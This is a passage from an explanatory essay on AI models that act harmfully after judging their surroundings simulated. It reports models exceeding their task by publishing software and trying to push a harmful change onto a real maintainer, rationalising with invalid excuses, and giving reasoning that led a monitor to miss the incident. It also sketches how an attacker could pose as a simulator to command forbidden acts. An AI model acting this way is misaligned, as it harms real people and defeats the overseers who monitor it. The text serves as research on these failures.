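In July, Anthropic judged that the incidents were closer to a failure of the test setup than of the models' alignment. It said the models had done what the exercise asked, in the false but arguably reasonable belief that everything they could reach was simulated. Critics replied that a model's written reasoning does not reliably show what it believes, and that a model may adopt a belief because it lets the model finish its task. In September, Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

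Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5's belief that the internet was simulated was guiding its actions. It went back to two early points in the transcript, edited the latest results to look more clearly real or more clearly simulated, and let the model continue for five turns. At the second point, Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the software. Evidence that the internet was real raised the share of reruns in which the model said it was or might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead in about 45% of reruns whichever evidence it saw. In one, it said it was "proceeding regardless" after remarking that this was either the real thing or a very complete simulation.

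The only change that stopped Mythos 5 from ever going ahead with its original plan was a line Anthropic added stating outright that the machine was live on the public internet and was not a replica. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of reruns.

The internal research model responded differently, and its actions depended on whether its reasoning said that the internet was real. Anthropic reran the model from the point where it had recognized the company, writing the start of its next piece of reasoning for it. The model backed off every time when the inserted words said that the internet was real, never when they said that it was simulated, and in 14% of reruns when they were neutral.

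### A belief or an excuse

Several further findings suggest that Mythos 5 was partly making excuses. Anthropic showed the results that the model had received during its run, one at a time, to fresh instances of Mythos 5 that knew nothing else about the task. They judged 79% of these results to be signs of a real system, while the model had read only about 1% of them that way during the run. The model could evidently interpret the evidence correctly, but something about being in the middle of the task stopped it.

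Its answers to questions also changed during the run. Shortly after it decided to publish the software, it acknowledged in up to 88% of its answers that its actions might affect the real world. That share fell to about 15% by action 250, out of about 1,880, and was close to zero when it published the software, though nothing it had learned in between justified the change. It was also about twice as likely to admit possible harm (27% against 13%) when Anthropic described the question as a private note that the operators wouldn't read.

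In one exchange, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. The questioner pointed out that it had said it wouldn't take this step against a real target, and asked why it was going ahead. A 5% chance of attacking a stranger was a reason to stop or investigate. Mythos 5 instead called the 5% estimate a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2%. Across the cases in which it admitted some risk and was then asked this question, 56% of the time it fell back on certainty that the target wasn't real, and 7% of the time it stopped or limited what it was doing.

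Anthropic also used tools that translate the model's internal activity into words. For 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, the tools' output described the environment as real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model was using the simulation claim as an excuse, because the tools' descriptions are sometimes false.

A separate accident led to similar findings. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave them internet access for its own cybersecurity exercises. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it tried unsuccessfully to get the maintainer of a public software project, a real person it called a "persona", to accept a harmful change. The institute's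 first report, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, said it was uncertain how far the model had recognized that it was acting against real people.

During a long task, software periodically replaces a model's history with a summary. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the summary from just before Mythos 5's attack, adding up to 16 pieces of information which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either asked Mythos 5 about the situation or let it continue, with another program simulating the internet. After about four edits, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But it went on attacking in every run they observed, even with all 16 edits. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in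 3 of 25 runs.

Five of the six other models the researchers tested this way also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, the models said that attacking would cause real harm. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

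Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid reasons that the models gave for thinking that the maintainer was simulated, and found none for thinking that he was real. Mythos 5, for instance, often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained instructions for AI coding assistants, although many human programmers use such assistants. Mythos 5 gave more invalid reasons than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability can't explain them. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and think that the likely motive was to complete the task.

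One flat statement stopped Mythos 5 in Anthropic's experiment, while 16 edits had no effect in the institute's. The difference is most likely due to where the information appeared. Anthropic's statement came immediately before the model's next action, while the institute's edits were part of a long summary. In another of Anthropic's experiments, a reminder to leave outside systems alone stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns if it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% if the model had taken three turns since reading it.

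People sometimes persuade themselves of something because it is convenient and then sincerely act on it, so a belief can also be an excuse. The internal research model fits this description well. It read the evidence with a bias toward simulation, but backed off every time its reasoning began with a statement that the target was real. Mythos 5 looks worse, since it carried on after admitting that the target might be real.

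When Mythos 5's stated probability of being in a simulation rose from 11% to 88%, its behavior did not visibly change. An attacker who relied only on the number of copies might therefore have little influence on a model like it. Motivated reasoning should also make a model more willing to accept that it is simulated when this helps it finish its task than when the attacker wants it to abandon the task. No experiment has tested this, because none has combined a claim about simulation with a demand from the supposed simulator.

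An AI's stated belief that its situation isn't real can also mislead its overseers. One of Anthropic's AI monitoring systems would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning convinced the monitor that nothing was real. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the reasoning and about 50% when it couldn't.

### Why models lean toward simulation

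Anthropic suspects that training is part of the explanation. Many of its models' training tasks are simulations, so a model that is unsure where it is may have learned to assume that it is in one. Someone who accepts the indifference principle could defend that assumption, since most of the situations such a model encounters really are simulated. The plan described earlier, to release an AI into a series of false worlds until it distrusts every release, would probably produce the same assumption.

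It is more dangerous for a model to conclude that anything is allowed in a simulation than to conclude that it is in one. Anthropic found that in about 0.025% of training episodes, Mythos 5 justified reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that a website or program was only a mock-up. In one episode, it bought a ticket with a colleague's credit card. The card and the colleague were in fact simulated, but a model that can't reliably tell a simulation from reality will eventually do the same with a real card. The habit became less common during training, so training doesn't seem to have rewarded it consistently, and Anthropic did not find a single root cause.

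Anthropic found that a version of Mythos 5 trained with more exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible showed much less biased reasoning. It had left some of these exercises out when training Mythos 5, partly because it suspected they made models lazy, and it now considers this a mistake.

In a simulated version of the accidents, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% and 33% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. All three did so only after describing the situation as fake in some way. In about a quarter of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it accepted that the computer systems were real but decided that the people were bots or actors. The newer models were less likely to conclude that they were in a simulation, and less likely to do serious harm when they did conclude this. Because the test was a simulation, models that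 called it one were correct, which makes the newer models' 31% and 33% hard to interpret.

### How models judge their own situation

Models were voicing such suspicions before these accidents. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 told its testers that it thought they were testing it, and that it would prefer them to be honest about it. It is less clear whether models can tell when they are being tested. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), four models acted as research assistants in a simulated AI company, and none could reliably distinguish records of these tests from records of real use.

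Some later models are much more suspicious. Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models on 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios. They counted how often each model's reasoning included the correct claim that the results from its software tools were made up, and how often each model tried to deliver harmful code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Stated that its tool results were made up | Tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider |
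|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 89% | 32% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24% | 7% |
| Mythos 5 | Under 10% | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | Under 10% | 8% |
| Opus 5 | Under 10% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Under 10% | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 | Under 10% | 0% |

Suspicion of this kind doesn't predict conduct across models. GPT-6 Astra nearly always said that its results were fake and attacked in about a third of runs, while Mythos 5 rarely said so and attacked in most. (A model can also think that a website is simulated without thinking that its tools are inventing results, so the first column understates how often these models suspected a simulation.)

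Whether a model suspects that somebody is testing its alignment, meaning whether it would behave well, seems to matter more than whether it suspects a simulation. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in such a test in only 2% of runs. Newer Claude models considered this far more often and attacked far less. The researchers say that awareness of such a test generally leads models not to attack, and they can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better values. A model that thinks nothing is real may feel free to do as it likes, but a model in the same simulated world that thinks somebody is judging it has a reason to be careful. Anthropic capture, in which an AI behaves well to please its possible simulators, therefore requires the AI to think that somebody may be judging it. Thinking only that nothing is real could make an AI more dangerous.

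The accidents also show why a model's belief that it is in a simulation shouldn't excuse bad conduct in a test. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers count such conduct as important evidence even when the model says nothing is real, because models sometimes say this when it is false.

Models can also estimate these probabilities when asked. When a user asked Claude Opus 4.7, which was working as a coding assistant, how likely their conversation was to be a test, it answered 30 to 40%. It reasoned that an ordinary user would rarely ask such a question, which made a test more likely, but that the personal files it could see were more detailed than a tester would usually invent.

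The user then suggested an argument much like the one from copies. Testers may run prompts of this kind thousands of times, so perhaps the model should weight each possibility by the number of such conversations. Opus 4.7 calculated that this would make it about 99.9% likely that it was in a test. It objected that it should count only conversations that also included files like the ones in front of it, and settled on 45%. The argument moved its estimate by only about ten points, and its objection resembles Elga's restriction of the indifference principle to individuals whose experiences match. This was a single conversation with a user who was pressing for exact figures, so the numbers mean little. Opus 4.7 had also said at the start that being unable to tell research from casual curiosity was a reason not to behave differently in either case, and a model that kept to that rule would be very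 hard to capture.

### Simulation Theology

*A testable framework for AI alignment* (Habdank, 2026) proposes training AIs to believe that they are in a simulation, an approach it calls Simulation Theology. The idea comes from research on people with psychopathic traits, who often behave well only while somebody is watching. Habdank cites evidence that such people commit fewer antisocial acts if they believe in a God who sees everything and punishes wrongdoing. He wants to give AIs a comparable belief, in terms they would find natural.

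In this doctrine, our universe is a training environment, like the simulated worlds engineers use to train robots. Its creator, the "Higher-Level Optimizer", is using human lives to train a shared human mind for work in base reality. An AI can't be transferred to base reality and exists only as long as the simulation runs. If an AI killed, enslaved or pacified humanity, the simulation would lose its purpose and the Optimizer would probably shut it down. The Optimizer sees every computation, so deception is useless. It can also intervene by nudging probabilities or, rarely, by breaking the laws of physics.

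Habdank presents the doctrine as a hypothesis about what would make AIs behave better and does not claim that it is true. The paper reports no experiments but proposes four stages of testing. Researchers would first train existing models on scenarios based on the doctrine and measure their honesty. They would then look inside the models for signs of the belief, write it into the principles that guide a model's training, and finally include it in the model's initial training.

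Habdank acknowledges that an AI might only pretend to believe the doctrine, and that a superintelligence might reject it or find loopholes in it. The first problem also came up in the accidents, where it was hard to tell what Mythos 5 believed even with its full reasoning available. The second is serious because the doctrine gives the AI a selfish reason to behave well, and an AI with no other reason would have none left if it became convinced that it was in base reality.

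Habdank does not discuss an outsider who poses as the Optimizer. Such an attacker wouldn't need to run any copies, because an AI trained in Simulation Theology would already believe that it was simulated and that its simulator could destroy it. In the inequality for yielding, s would be close to 1 and T would be the AI's own destruction, so almost any demand that seemed to come from the Optimizer would be worth obeying.

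The doctrine gives some protection, because an AI that accepted it should be suspicious of an order to harm humanity. But the Optimizer is supposed to be cultivating qualities such as resilience under adversity in people, so an attacker could present a disaster as useful training. Under the doctrine, an AI can also never fully know the Optimizer's goals. Habdank includes this to discourage AIs from trying to game the simulation, but it would also make a forged command harder to dismiss.

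Faking a sign from the Optimizer might also be easy. The doctrine encourages AIs to treat lucky coincidences in human history as evidence of intervention. Someone who controls what an AI reads can supply such coincidences, or fake a miracle if they control all its inputs.

Developers could try to close this gap by teaching the AI that the Optimizer never gives orders. Habdank's second stage would check whether this belief remains stable under hostile prompts. Researchers could add a test that compares a model taught this belief with one that wasn't. Both would receive a message that falsely claims to come from the Optimizer and asks for something their developers have forbidden.
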